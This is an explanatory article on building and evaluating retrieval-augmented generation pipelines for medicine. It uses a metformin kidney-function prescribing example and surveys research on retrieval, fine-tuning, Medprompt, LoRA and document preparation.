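# Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine: building and evaluating the pipelines

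## What retrieval-augmented generation is and why medicine uses it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer a question using retrieved documents, rather than only what it learned in training. Software searches a collection of documents (the corpus) and copies the best-matching pieces into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with references. In medicine, the corpus may hold journal articles, clinical guidelines, drug labels, textbooks or the records of a single patient.

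Take a prescribing question. A doctor has a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38, and wants to know whether the patient should start metformin, a tablet that lowers blood sugar. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, measures how well the kidneys filter the blood. Lower is worse, and a healthy young adult's is around 100. It matters here because metformin can bring on lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill, and poor kidney function raises the risk. The US rules stand in section 2.3 of the drug's label, for instance in Cardinal Health's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2025):

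| eGFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | Patient not yet taking metformin | Patient already taking metformin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 45 | Starting is not recommended | Weigh the benefits and risks of continuing |
| Below 30 | Do not use | Stop |

So this patient should not normally start metformin. If the same patient had already been taking it for two years, the doctor might reasonably continue it. A system that confuses starting with continuing will answer incorrectly even when it has retrieved the right document.

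### Answering from training alone

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of text until the model predicts the next word well, and the model then writes an answer by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. Whatever it can state about metformin comes from those weights, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) showed this in BART, a language model of the time. Given the opening words "The Sun", BART completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* with no document to copy from.

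This works well for common facts, but in medicine it runs into three problems. The best known is the knowledge cutoff. Training data ends at some date, so the weights contain no later information. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of KP.3, a new COVID-19 variant, which a model trained before the variant appeared cannot describe.

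Rules that changed before the cutoff are a less obvious problem, because the old texts stay in the training data beside the new ones. For example, until 2016 the US label for metformin used serum creatinine, a single blood test, and warned against the drug for men at or above 1.5 mg/dL and women at or above 1.4, according to *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney institute. The US drug regulator, FDA (2016), then reviewed the evidence, required manufacturers to switch to eGFR, and allowed the drug for some patients with moderately impaired kidneys. Two decades of writing about metformin predate that change. A doctor cannot apply the older rule to the question above, which gives no creatinine value.

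Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested how often models give outdated medical answers. They built 16,501 questions from systematic reviews and picked out 512 on which the medical consensus had changed over time. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could give the guideline in force in a named year. Accuracy on superseded versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones. Models seem to rely on outdated knowledge yet struggle to recall it on request most likely because their weights hold old and new versions with no reliable date attached to either.

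Outdated knowledge can also cause errors one step earlier, when kidney function is estimated. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of language models using outdated race-based equations for this. Such an error would change the estimate of 38 before anyone asked about metformin.

The second problem is that models make things up. A model produces likely text whether or not its weights hold the fact in question, and the text is equally fluent either way. Researchers call the false statements hallucinations. References are especially prone to this, since a made-up citation needs only plausible authors, a plausible journal and a year. In *Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023), physicians graded the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which backed its statements with correct sources only 56%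 of the time. That model is many generations old, so the figure is no guide to current error rates, but it explains why medical researchers turned to retrieval so early.

The third problem remains even when the answer is right. A strong current model may well answer the metformin question correctly unaided, because the rule is ten years old and widely repeated. But the doctor can't tell a correct recollection from a stale one without looking up the label, and then the model has saved no work. With retrieval, the answer comes with a passage that the doctor can open. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing use of retrieval-augmented generation in health care to this traceability and verifiability.

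### Origins

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, gave the method its name in 2020. They joined BART to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For a question *x*, the retriever (the component that ranks passages) gave each passage *z* a probability. BART then gave each possible answer *y* a probability in the light of that passage, and the system added up the products over the k highest-ranked passages, the top-k:

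p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In the experiment most relevant to medicine, Lewis and colleagues asked the system to name the holders of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, without any retraining between runs. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. By the same principle, a hospital that replaces an old drug label in its corpus can change the system's answers the same afternoon.

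Almanac, from a team at Stanford, was among the first medical systems of this kind. Zakka and colleagues gave an OpenAI model access to a set of curated medical websites, a database and a calculator, and wrote 130 clinical questions to compare it with ChatGPT. Physicians scored Almanac 18 percentage points higher on factuality and found no significant difference in completeness, but preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time. The factuality gain needs careful interpretation because the rubric counted a valid citation as part of factuality, which favoured the system with a search engine, and because the two systems wrote so differently that the graders could often guess which was which. In a larger comparison in 2024, with 314 questions and newer competing systems, Almanac came out ahead on completeness and user preference as well.

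### The basic pipeline

Most of the work happens before any question arrives. Software first splits each document into passages, because a whole guideline is too long and too varied to match against one question. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a typical case, in which software cut 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents into passages of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlapped by 20%, so that a sentence cut off at the edge of one had a good chance of appearing whole in the next. The metformin label would divide more naturally along its numbered sections, such as 2.1 on adult doses and 2.3 on kidney function.

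Indexing comes next. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things have similar embeddings. Almanac's embeddings were 1,536 numbers long. The index stores each embedding with its passage.

When the doctor asks about metformin, the same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and the retriever ranks the passages by how close their lists are to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The system keeps the top k passages; Lewis and colleagues trained theirs with k set to 5 or 10. Section 2.3 should rank first, but section 2.1, which gives the *starting* dose as 500 mg twice a day or 850 mg once a day, is also about starting metformin and may score nearly as well. A model that received only section 2.1 could give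 a dose but would not have the warning in section 2.3.

Some designs guard against poor matches. Almanac discarded every passage with a similarity score under 0.83 and, if none remained, instructed the model to reply that it lacked the information to answer.

The software then builds the prompt, the text that goes into the model. Without retrieval, the prompt is only the doctor's question, and the model has to answer from its weights. With retrieval, the prompt starts with an instruction to answer from the numbered passages below and cite them, followed by the passages and then the question. One passage has the heading "metformin label, section 2.3" and a date. It contains the line "Initiation is not recommended in patients with eGFR between 30 to 45", with the separate rule for patients already taking the drug close by.

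From this passage, the model can write that the patient should not normally start metformin, because the label advises against starting it at an eGFR of 38, and cite section 2.3. The model uses the passage only because it is in the prompt. Unlike fine-tuning, retrieval does not change the model's weights. The citation makes the answer quicker to check, but the answer still needs checking. Yang and colleagues point out that a person must still work out which part of an answer rests on which passage.

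Reviewers call this basic sequence of indexing, retrieving and generating "naive RAG". Advanced RAG adds steps before and after the search, such as rewriting the question or reordering the results, and modular RAG lets a developer combine such parts to suit the task.

### What medical systems are built from

The fullest count of studies on the topic is in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*, a scoping review by Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), led from Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. The reviewers searched four databases up to July 2025 and included 251 studies. The totals below differ because some studies didn't report every detail.

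| Component | What the studies used |
|---|---|
| Access to data | Public only 184; private only 36; both 9 |
| Commonest documents | Biomedical literature 90; guidelines 68; online information 39; health records 34; textbooks 31 |
| Search | Embeddings 189; keywords 11; both 24 |
| Language model | Proprietary 103; open-weight 85; both 55 |

The typical system in the literature searches PubMed or a set of guidelines using embeddings and passes the results to a general-purpose commercial model, most often one of OpenAI's. Few systems used models built specially for medicine, partly because outside researchers could not access the proprietary ones.

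The share of private data is small, even though Yang and colleagues list access to patient records and hospital guidelines among the things a model lacks on its own. They attribute this to privacy rules, weak collaboration between institutions and the complexity of the work. Published results therefore apply mostly to questions of general medical knowledge, like the metformin one, and much less to questions that depend on a particular patient's chart.

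Most of the embedding models learned mainly from English text, and 78.9% of the 70 studies that Amugongo and colleagues reviewed used English datasets, while the rest used Chinese ones. Both reviews stopped collecting studies in 2025, so the language models they counted are well behind those of late 2026. The description of the pipelines is probably less outdated than any accuracy figure from the same studies.

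The most common use is answering medical questions, for clinicians looking for evidence and for patients who want an explanation. Other systems draft radiology or pathology reports, summarise long records, or extract structured data from free text. Yang and colleagues consider these clerical uses a safer place to start, since a wrong answer to a clinical question can mislead a doctor directly. Yet only 24 of the 251 studies addressed safety, and 7 examined bias.

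Narrower reviews give much the same reasons for using retrieval. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing*, cite hallucination, limited specialist knowledge and slow updating. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found that retrieval was the most studied remedy for hallucination, with 18 studies. That count reflects researchers' interest and is little evidence of how well retrieval works.

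### True statements and supported statements

When an answer comes with retrieved passages, each statement in it can be judged on both factuality and faithfulness. A statement is factual if it is true, whatever its source, and faithful if the passages support it, even if it is false.

Suppose the retriever returns only section 2.1 of the metformin label, which covers doses. The model answers that a patient with an eGFR of 38 should not normally start the drug, and cites section 2.1. The statement is factual but not faithful, because the rule came from the model's parametric knowledge. A doctor who opens the citation will find nothing about kidneys. Lewis and colleagues measured something similar in 2020 on a set of general questions. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, their system still produced it 11.8% of the time.

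Now suppose the corpus still contains a 2015 metformin label. The model generates the answer that a creatinine of 1.6 rules out metformin for a man, and cites that label. The answer is faithful to its source but ten years out of date. Checking the citation won't expose the error, because the cited page supports the answer. To avoid the error, the doctor would have to notice the date, or the hospital would have to have removed the label.

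Even a current passage in the prompt does not guarantee a faithful answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the updated text of guidelines that had changed. The models recognised the revision more often than they fully incorporated it into their advice, and the gap was 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses and fully incorporated it in 58.5%. Some omissions were harmless, but two clinicians who reviewed 144 incomplete responses judged 61 of them clinically incorrect. In the metformin example, a comparable error would be an answer that cites the eGFR rule and then tells the doctor to check that creatinine is below 1.5.

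## Choosing how to adapt a model: prompting, examples, fine-tuning or retrieval

A builder who wants better answers to the metformin question can add instructions, solved examples or retrieved passages to the text that goes into the model, or change the model's weights by fine-tuning. Most of the differences in cost, speed and traceability between these methods depend on whether they change the text or the weights.

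### Instructions and solved examples

Writing an instruction takes the least work. The metformin prompt might tell the model to establish whether the patient already takes the drug, then answer in two sentences. The builder can also ask the model to reason step by step before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. This helps because each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Once it has written "this patient has not started metformin", it is more likely to continue with the rule for starting the drug.

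In-context learning puts a few solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. A fixed set of five examples shows the format well enough but can't resemble every question in medicine. Software can instead keep a large bank of solved questions and pick those whose embeddings are closest to the new question's.

Picking examples this way uses the same search technique as RAG, but it retrieves solved questions that show the model how to answer, rather than sources such as drug labels that give it the rule. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, tested the use of similar examples on seven open-weight models, which had to infer from a description of a seizure where in the brain it began. Each prompt held three similar labelled cases, and the software shuffled the list of brain regions over five runs. Scores rose in six models, but confidence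 intervals supported the gain in only four, and a second statistical test supported it in only one.

The same team also tested a simple program that relied on the labels of similar cases, without a language model. It scored 55.7 out of 100, but 49.0 once the researchers kept cases from the same publication together. Some of the apparent benefit of similar examples can therefore come from near-duplicates in the bank.

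### Medprompt

The best-known medical use of these techniques is Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, built at Microsoft for GPT-4. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Medprompt reached 90.2% without any fine-tuning. It works as follows:

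1. Software embeds every question in a training set. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each, and the software discards the example if the answer is wrong, on the assumption that the reasoning can't be trusted either.
2. When a new question arrives, the software finds the five most similar examples by cosine similarity and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins. Shuffling counters the model's tendency to favour certain positions in the list.

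Step-by-step reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and solved examples and voting added 2.2 each, though these gains depend on the order in which the team added the techniques. GPT-4 also scored higher with examples that used its own reasoning than with examples that used reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%, with fixed examples and no voting). In *OpenMedLM* (2024), Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues also used the same techniques to raise the score of Yi 34B, an open-weight model, from 58.4% to 72.6%.

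Medprompt soon became outdated, however. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five solved examples lowered its accuracy, though voting still helped. A builder who reused the old prompt with the new model without testing it might have spent more money and got less accurate answers.

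A more basic limit for clinical use is that the doctor's metformin question has no answer options to shuffle or count. Nori and colleagues suggest choosing the free-text answer closest to all the others, but they did not test this. If the model learned an outdated rule in training, five runs may well produce the same outdated answer.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning resumes training on new material. Continued pretraining uses ordinary text, such as journal articles, and the model is still trained to predict the next word. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of questions and desired answers, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If training changes every weight, each adapted version is as large as the original, which was 350 GB for GPT-3.

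Most builders avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where *r* is a small rank that the builder chooses. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B.

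LoRA therefore trains *r*(*d* + *k*) values for one matrix. For the example in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, about 0.4% as many as the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. In one set-up, the adaptation file shrank to 35 MB. After training, a builder can permanently add BA to W₀, so the adapted model takes no longer to answer than the original. Training a small model takes little equipment. In *TriageRAG*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 mostly medical examples in 80 minutes, using two A100s, a data-centre chip from 2020.

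LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is still not a good way to add facts. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models learn examples that contain new facts more slowly than examples that match their existing knowledge, and they hallucinate more once they have learned the new facts. This may be because a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts, according to work cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). A model trained on a new eGFR limit for metformin might then give the same number for another drug. Maharjan and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new material.

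### What each method costs

The table compares retrieval with the other methods on what a builder has to decide.

| | Instructions | Solved examples | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A written rule | A few solved questions, or a large bank | Often thousands of examples, or plain text | A document collection |
| Computing beforehand | None | Little | Minutes to days on specialist chips | One embedding per passage |
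| Cost per question | Lowest | Longer prompt, times the number of votes | About the same as the base model | Longer prompt plus a search |
| Taking in a new fact | Edit the prompt | Find and correct the affected examples | Retrain and retest | Replace the document and re-index |
| Source for the reader | Only if the prompt includes one | None | None | The retrieved passage |
| Private data | In every prompt | In the prompts that use it | In the weights | In the index, and in prompts that retrieve it |
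| New base model | Retest | Retest | Retrain | Keep the index and retest |

The cost per question varies more than the table suggests. Nori and colleagues priced all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2024. GPT-4o with a few examples scored 88% for about $5 (0.4 cents per question), the same model with Medprompt scored 92% for about $50 (4 cents), and a vote across five o1-preview runs scored 96% for about $500 (39 cents). At GPT-4o's price at the time, five retrieved passages of 500 tokens each would have added about 0.6 cents per question. Prices have changed since, but a prompt with passages still costs much less than repeated runs of a model that reasons at length.

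Privacy can rule out a method. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAFT* that language models can memorise training data and repeat it. A hospital that fine-tunes on patient records therefore has to treat the resulting weights as confidential, and it has no simple way to delete one patient's data from them. With retrieval, the records stay in a database, where the hospital can delete them or restrict who sees them, but any passage the search returns still goes to whoever runs the model. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines reduces that exposure, and Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) recommend such models for this reason in *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*.

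Builders most easily overlook the work of replacing the base model. A LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, so a new model requires a new training run. A document index depends on the embedding model, so builders can keep it when they change the base model. Because strong new models arrive every few months, this is a strong reason to favour retrieval.

### One changed threshold

Suppose the regulator lowered the eGFR cut-off for starting metformin from 45 to 35. This hypothetical change would reverse the answer for the patient with an eGFR of 38, who could then start the drug.

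A system that relies on instructions can be updated within minutes by adding a line to the prompt. This works for one rule or twenty, but it would not work for medicine as a whole. Zeng and colleagues collected 1,709 changed recommendations from 275 series of guidelines, including 152 changes to doses or schedules.

Solved examples need more care, because someone has to find every example that relies on the old limit of 45. Medprompt's filter keeps an example when GPT-4's answer matches the stored one, so until someone corrects the stored answers, it will accept reasoning based on the old limit and reject reasoning based on the new one.

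Fine-tuning is the worst of these methods for updating individual facts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used LoRA and five other methods to train three small models on single medical facts, choosing questions the models had got wrong. After LoRA training on the right answers, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.6% of these questions correctly in one of the two datasets, and 41.6% of questions that applied the same facts to a new clinical scenario. It also got wrong almost three in ten of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on an explanation along with the answer helped somewhat. Larger models may do better, but no hospital would accept an update about metformin that caused so many errors on other topics.

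If the threshold changed, the advice on monitoring kidney function would probably also have to change. More generally, *MedREK* (2025) notes that a revised guideline often affects several related facts at once, while most methods for editing medical models handle one at a time.

With retrieval, someone replaces the label, and the software embeds the new passages and deletes the old ones. The next answer can then cite the new rule, but the model may still misapply it, as Zeng and colleagues' results in the previous section showed. Models had particular difficulty when new evidence replaced earlier advice outright. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Its prompts contained both the old recommendation and the new evidence, much as search results would if nobody had deleted the old label. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced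 the share of all responses containing outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but full incorporation barely changed.

Retrieval is the best of the four methods here. The team should still remove the old label, then test the system with patients on either side of the new limit, for example at 34, 36 and 44.

### Training a model to use what it retrieves

Retrieval and fine-tuning combine well, since retrieval supplies text and fine-tuning can improve how a model uses it. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that models already tuned for medicine made better use of retrieved evidence than general ones.

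RAFT fine-tunes a model to answer questions from a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents. A training example normally contains a question, the document that answers it, and four distractors, which are documents that don't help. The target answer reasons step by step and quotes the right document word for word. In some of the examples (a fifth, for instance), Zhang and colleagues supplied only distractors. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, RAFT scored 73.3%, against 71.6% for ordinary fine-tuning combined with retrieval. Without the written reasoning, it scored 68.3%.

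Leaving the right document out of training examples makes sense because a real search often misses it. Varshney and Yadav studied what happens when training ignores this, building on SimRAG, in which a model writes practice questions from passages and keeps only those for which the retriever finds the original passage again. The filter is meant to remove bad questions, but it also removes every example in which the search failed, so the model learns to rely on whatever it receives. In their medical collection, the retriever found the original passage for only 48% of questions. When they put the missing passages back into the training examples, average accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.9% in computer science, but only from 64.8% to 63.7% in medicine.

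Both methods have a drawback for clinical use because they train the model to give the right answer even when no passage supports it. This rewards answers that are factual but unfaithful to the passages. Varshney and Yadav acknowledge that their method teaches a model to answer when abstaining might be better. A clinical team could keep the distractor-only examples but change their target answer to "these passages do not answer the question".

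A newer hybrid, *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), trains one LoRA adapter on document content and another on task format. Moving documents into weights shortens the prompt, but the doctor has no passage to check unless the builder also supplies the text.

### A procedure for choosing

The right method depends on why the model fails. Varshney and Yadav sort failures by asking each question four times without passages and four times with them, and count a question as known if the model gets at least three of the four right without help. A builder can adapt this before there is any retriever to test:

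1. Collect questions that real users ask, with answers that clinicians have agreed on. Set a fifth aside until the end, as Nori and colleagues did with Medprompt, to check that the final design works on questions nobody has tuned it to.
2. Put the rest to the model several times each, with a plain instruction and no passages.
3. Repeat the failures with the correct passage pasted in by hand.
4. Match each fault to a remedy using the table below.

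| Result | Fault | What to try, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alone, right with the passage | Missing knowledge | Retrieval |
| Right content, wrong layout or length | Format | A clearer instruction; fixed examples; LoRA |
| Wrong even with the passage | Weak reasoning or reading | A stronger model; more reasoning or voting; training with distractors |
| Right alone | None | Retrieval, if users need a source |

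For example, if a model receives section 2.3 of the current metformin label but applies the rule for continuing the drug to a patient who is starting it, the error is in how the model uses the text, and improving retrieval won't fix it.

The order of remedies assumes a free choice of model. A clinic that can run only a small model on its own computer may have to start with one tuned for medicine. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found that, at 4 billion parameters, medical tuning improved exam results but retrieval did not significantly improve them.

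Once the retriever exists, the builder repeats the test with the passages it finds. If the model answered a question correctly with the pasted passage but now fails because that passage is missing from the results, the system needs better documents or better search. Such cases are common in medicine. In Varshney and Yadav's medical practice questions, the model did not know the answer and the search missed the evidence 29% of the time, compared with about 7% in general science and computer science.

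## Choosing and preparing the documents

Some search failures come from problems with the documents that a better retriever can't fix. The document containing the evidence may be missing from the corpus, or the software may have garbled its text or cut it in the wrong place.

### What to put in the corpus

Medical sources differ in what they cover, how far doctors trust them, how quickly they change and who may copy them.

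| Source | Coverage | Authority | Currency | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | Nearly all published research, in summary | Single studies of mixed quality | New records daily | Free to download; publishers may own the text |
| Full-text articles | Methods, doses and tables, but only part of the literature is open | As above | As above | Varies by article |
| Textbooks | Broad, settled knowledge | High | Years between editions | Usually needs the publisher's permission |
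| StatPearls (an online collection of short clinical reviews) | Thousands of topics | Peer-reviewed, uneven | Revised article by article | No commercial use, no altered versions |
| Guidelines | Usually one condition each | High, often with graded evidence | Replaced every few years | Varies by issuing body |
| Drug labels | One product each | Approved by the regulator | Dated revisions | Free to download in the US |
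| Hospital protocols | Local practice | Staff are expected to follow them | Depends on whoever maintains them | The hospital's own |

The label is the obvious source for the metformin question, and using PubMed abstracts instead is risky. When the FDA relaxed its rule in 2016, it relied on published studies in which some patients with moderately impaired kidneys took the drug safely. An eGFR of 38 falls in that range. A system that searched only abstracts could faithfully cite several respectable studies that seem to support starting metformin and still miss the label's rule.

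The right label also depends on the country. European product information allows doctors to start metformin at this level of kidney function, at a reduced dose, so a hospital in Boston and one in Berlin need different labels. A builder who includes both has to record where each one applies.

With more documents, it is also harder for the right one to rank among the top few search results. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, searched 23.9 million PubMed titles and abstracts, 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 1.3 million other documents at once. That breadth suits exam questions on any subject. A prescribing tool for one hospital would probably do better with a few thousand documents that its pharmacists would accept as answers.

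Builders should settle the licences before they pay for any processing. A licence to read a document doesn't always allow storing it in an index, and one that allows storage may not allow showing users the cited passages.

### Getting text out of PDFs

Most guidelines come as PDFs. A PDF made on a computer stores characters and their positions but, as the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) explains, does not record which characters form a heading or a paragraph. A scanned PDF contains only images of its pages. The software therefore has to work out the reading order, and if it reads straight across a two-column page, it will join half of one sentence to half of another.

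Older programs converted PDFs to text using rules about spacing and font size. Most open systems now use small vision-language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which take an image of the page and write out its text. These models are still less accurate on complex tables and charts, and can take hours of GPU time to process thousands of pages. If a PDF contains usable text, copying the characters directly is faster and avoids misread digits. *From PDF to Evidence* (Lin and Du, 2026) used both methods on 26 clinical guidelines, copying text where possible and using a vision-language model for scanned pages.

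Small errors can be dangerous in medical text. If the software drops a less-than sign, "eGFR < 30" becomes "eGFR 30", and if it loses superscript formatting, 10⁹ becomes 109. A sensible check is to have someone compare every number and sign on the pages with doses and limits against the original.

US drug labels are available as XML, a format that explicitly marks each part of a document, so software doesn't have to infer their structure. For example, one metformin label (FDA, 2025) stores its document type and effective date, 26 February 2025, in coded fields.

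A pipeline can also skip text extraction and search images of the pages. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes a system that does this with 7,001 pages from 305 eye-care guidelines, so that tables and flowcharts keep their layout. Lin and Du tested a related image retriever, ColPali, on 199 questions about their own guidelines. It put the right page in the top five results for 49.7% of the questions, compared with 88.9% for a text search over whole pages. Newer image retrievers may do better, but builders should compare them with a text search.

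### Tables and flowcharts

The meaning of a number in a table depends on its row and column headings, and extraction often separates them. Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, measured how much careful preparation could help. They put the whole European hepatitis C guideline into the prompt of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the test involved no search. Two liver specialists wrote 20 questions: ten on the main text, five on tables and five describing a patient. The model answered each question five times in each set-up, and the specialists graded the answers without knowing which set-up produced them.

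| Set-up | All questions | Main text | Tables | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Raw text from the PDF | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned by hand, table images turned into spreadsheet files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Consistent structure, tables rewritten as lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same, plus instructions on reading the structure | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
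| The same, plus 54 solved examples | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The largest gain on table questions, from 60% to 96%, came when the team rewrote the tables as lists. But in the same step they also labelled every title, recommendation and block of evidence in the document, so the gain can't be attributed to the lists alone. The result also rests on only 25 answers, from five questions asked five times each, and repeated answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. In a separate test, GPT-4 extracted the relevant information from images of the tables only 16% of the time. Current models read tables much better, so these changes would probably help less now than in 2023, but the parsers of late 2026 still have trouble with merged cells.

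Software can turn a table into text one row at a time, repeating the column headings in each row so that each number stays with its condition even if the row is separated from the rest of the table. For metformin, one row would become "eGFR 30 to 45; patient not yet taking metformin: starting is not recommended; patient already taking metformin: weigh the benefits and risks of continuing".

Flowcharts are harder because their meaning depends on the route through them. For just one of the guidelines, Lin and Du had a vision-language model transcribe each flowchart as a list of arrows, and stored each arrow as a separate passage. The exact flowchart element reached the top five results for only 2 of 15 flowchart questions, partly because the other guidelines' flowcharts had not been transcribed this way. Single arrows are probably also too small to use as passages. One question asked for the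 drug options in two types of lung cancer, but the answer was split across two branches, so no passage covered both. A safer method is to write each complete route as a sentence and have a clinician check it against the figure.

### Splitting documents into passages

An embedding model can take in a limited amount of text, often 512 tokens, and many programs drop the rest without warning. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, a retriever called BGE-large had a recall of 66.0% in the first ten results when the software cut each document off at 512 tokens. Recall rose to 86.7% when the software split the documents into overlapping passages instead.

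Where the cuts fall also matters. The metformin label gives its kidney rules as a run of short bullet points, as in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride Prescribing Information*. A splitter that counts characters might divide them like this (the wording is shortened):

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Do not use below an eGFR of 30. Starting metformin is not recommended in patients with an |
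| B | eGFR between 30 and 45. Check eGFR at least once a year. If a patient taking metformin falls below 45, weigh the benefit and risk of continuing. |

The doctor asks about an eGFR of 38. Passage B contains the matching range and may well rank first, but its only complete rule is for patients who already take metformin. The model could then advise weighing the benefits and risks, and cite the current label in support. That advice would be wrong for a patient who has never taken the drug.

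Overlapping the passages by a sentence or two would fix this cut. Overlap helps less when a hospital rearranges the same rules under the headings "Starting metformin" and "Continuing metformin". A passage from the middle of the second list might read only "30 to 45: weigh benefits and risks", with its heading several lines back in another passage. The label also has a rule for stopping metformin around certain scans if the eGFR is between 30 and 60, so a patient with an eGFR of 38 fits three rules, and the eGFR alone doesn't determine which one applies.

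The usual remedy is to add the document title and headings to the start of every passage, for example "Metformin label, kidney function, patients not yet taking metformin". According to *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026), removing such prefixes changed the first result for 86.9% of queries. It is unclear whether the new results were better or worse, because the relevance ratings became unreliable once the text had changed. Lin and Du provide more direct evidence. When they removed the headings and table captions from their passages, the share of questions for which a keyword search found the right page in its top five results fell from 80.9% to 76.9%.

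*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of splitting the same text. The researchers merged chapters on nose surgery into one document and asked 30 questions about recovery. Everything after the split stayed the same, including the model (Gemini 1.0 Pro) and the number of passages it received (five). Two doctors rated the answers.

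| Splitting method | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate | Retrieved passages that were relevant | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 13% | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| Sentences grouped by topic | 30% | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Single statements, extracted by a language model | 33% | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 50% | 87% | 50% | 88% |

The adaptive method adds sentences to a passage as long as each new one is similar enough to those before it, up to about 500 words. It then adds a short generated heading at the top. Its accuracy ratings were significantly better than those for fixed-size splitting, but no other difference in accuracy between methods was significant. The headings may explain much of the gain, since early versions without them retrieved more of the relevant text but also more irrelevant text. The comparison with the topic method was also odd,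 because that method divided the whole document into about six passages and the system retrieved five of them.

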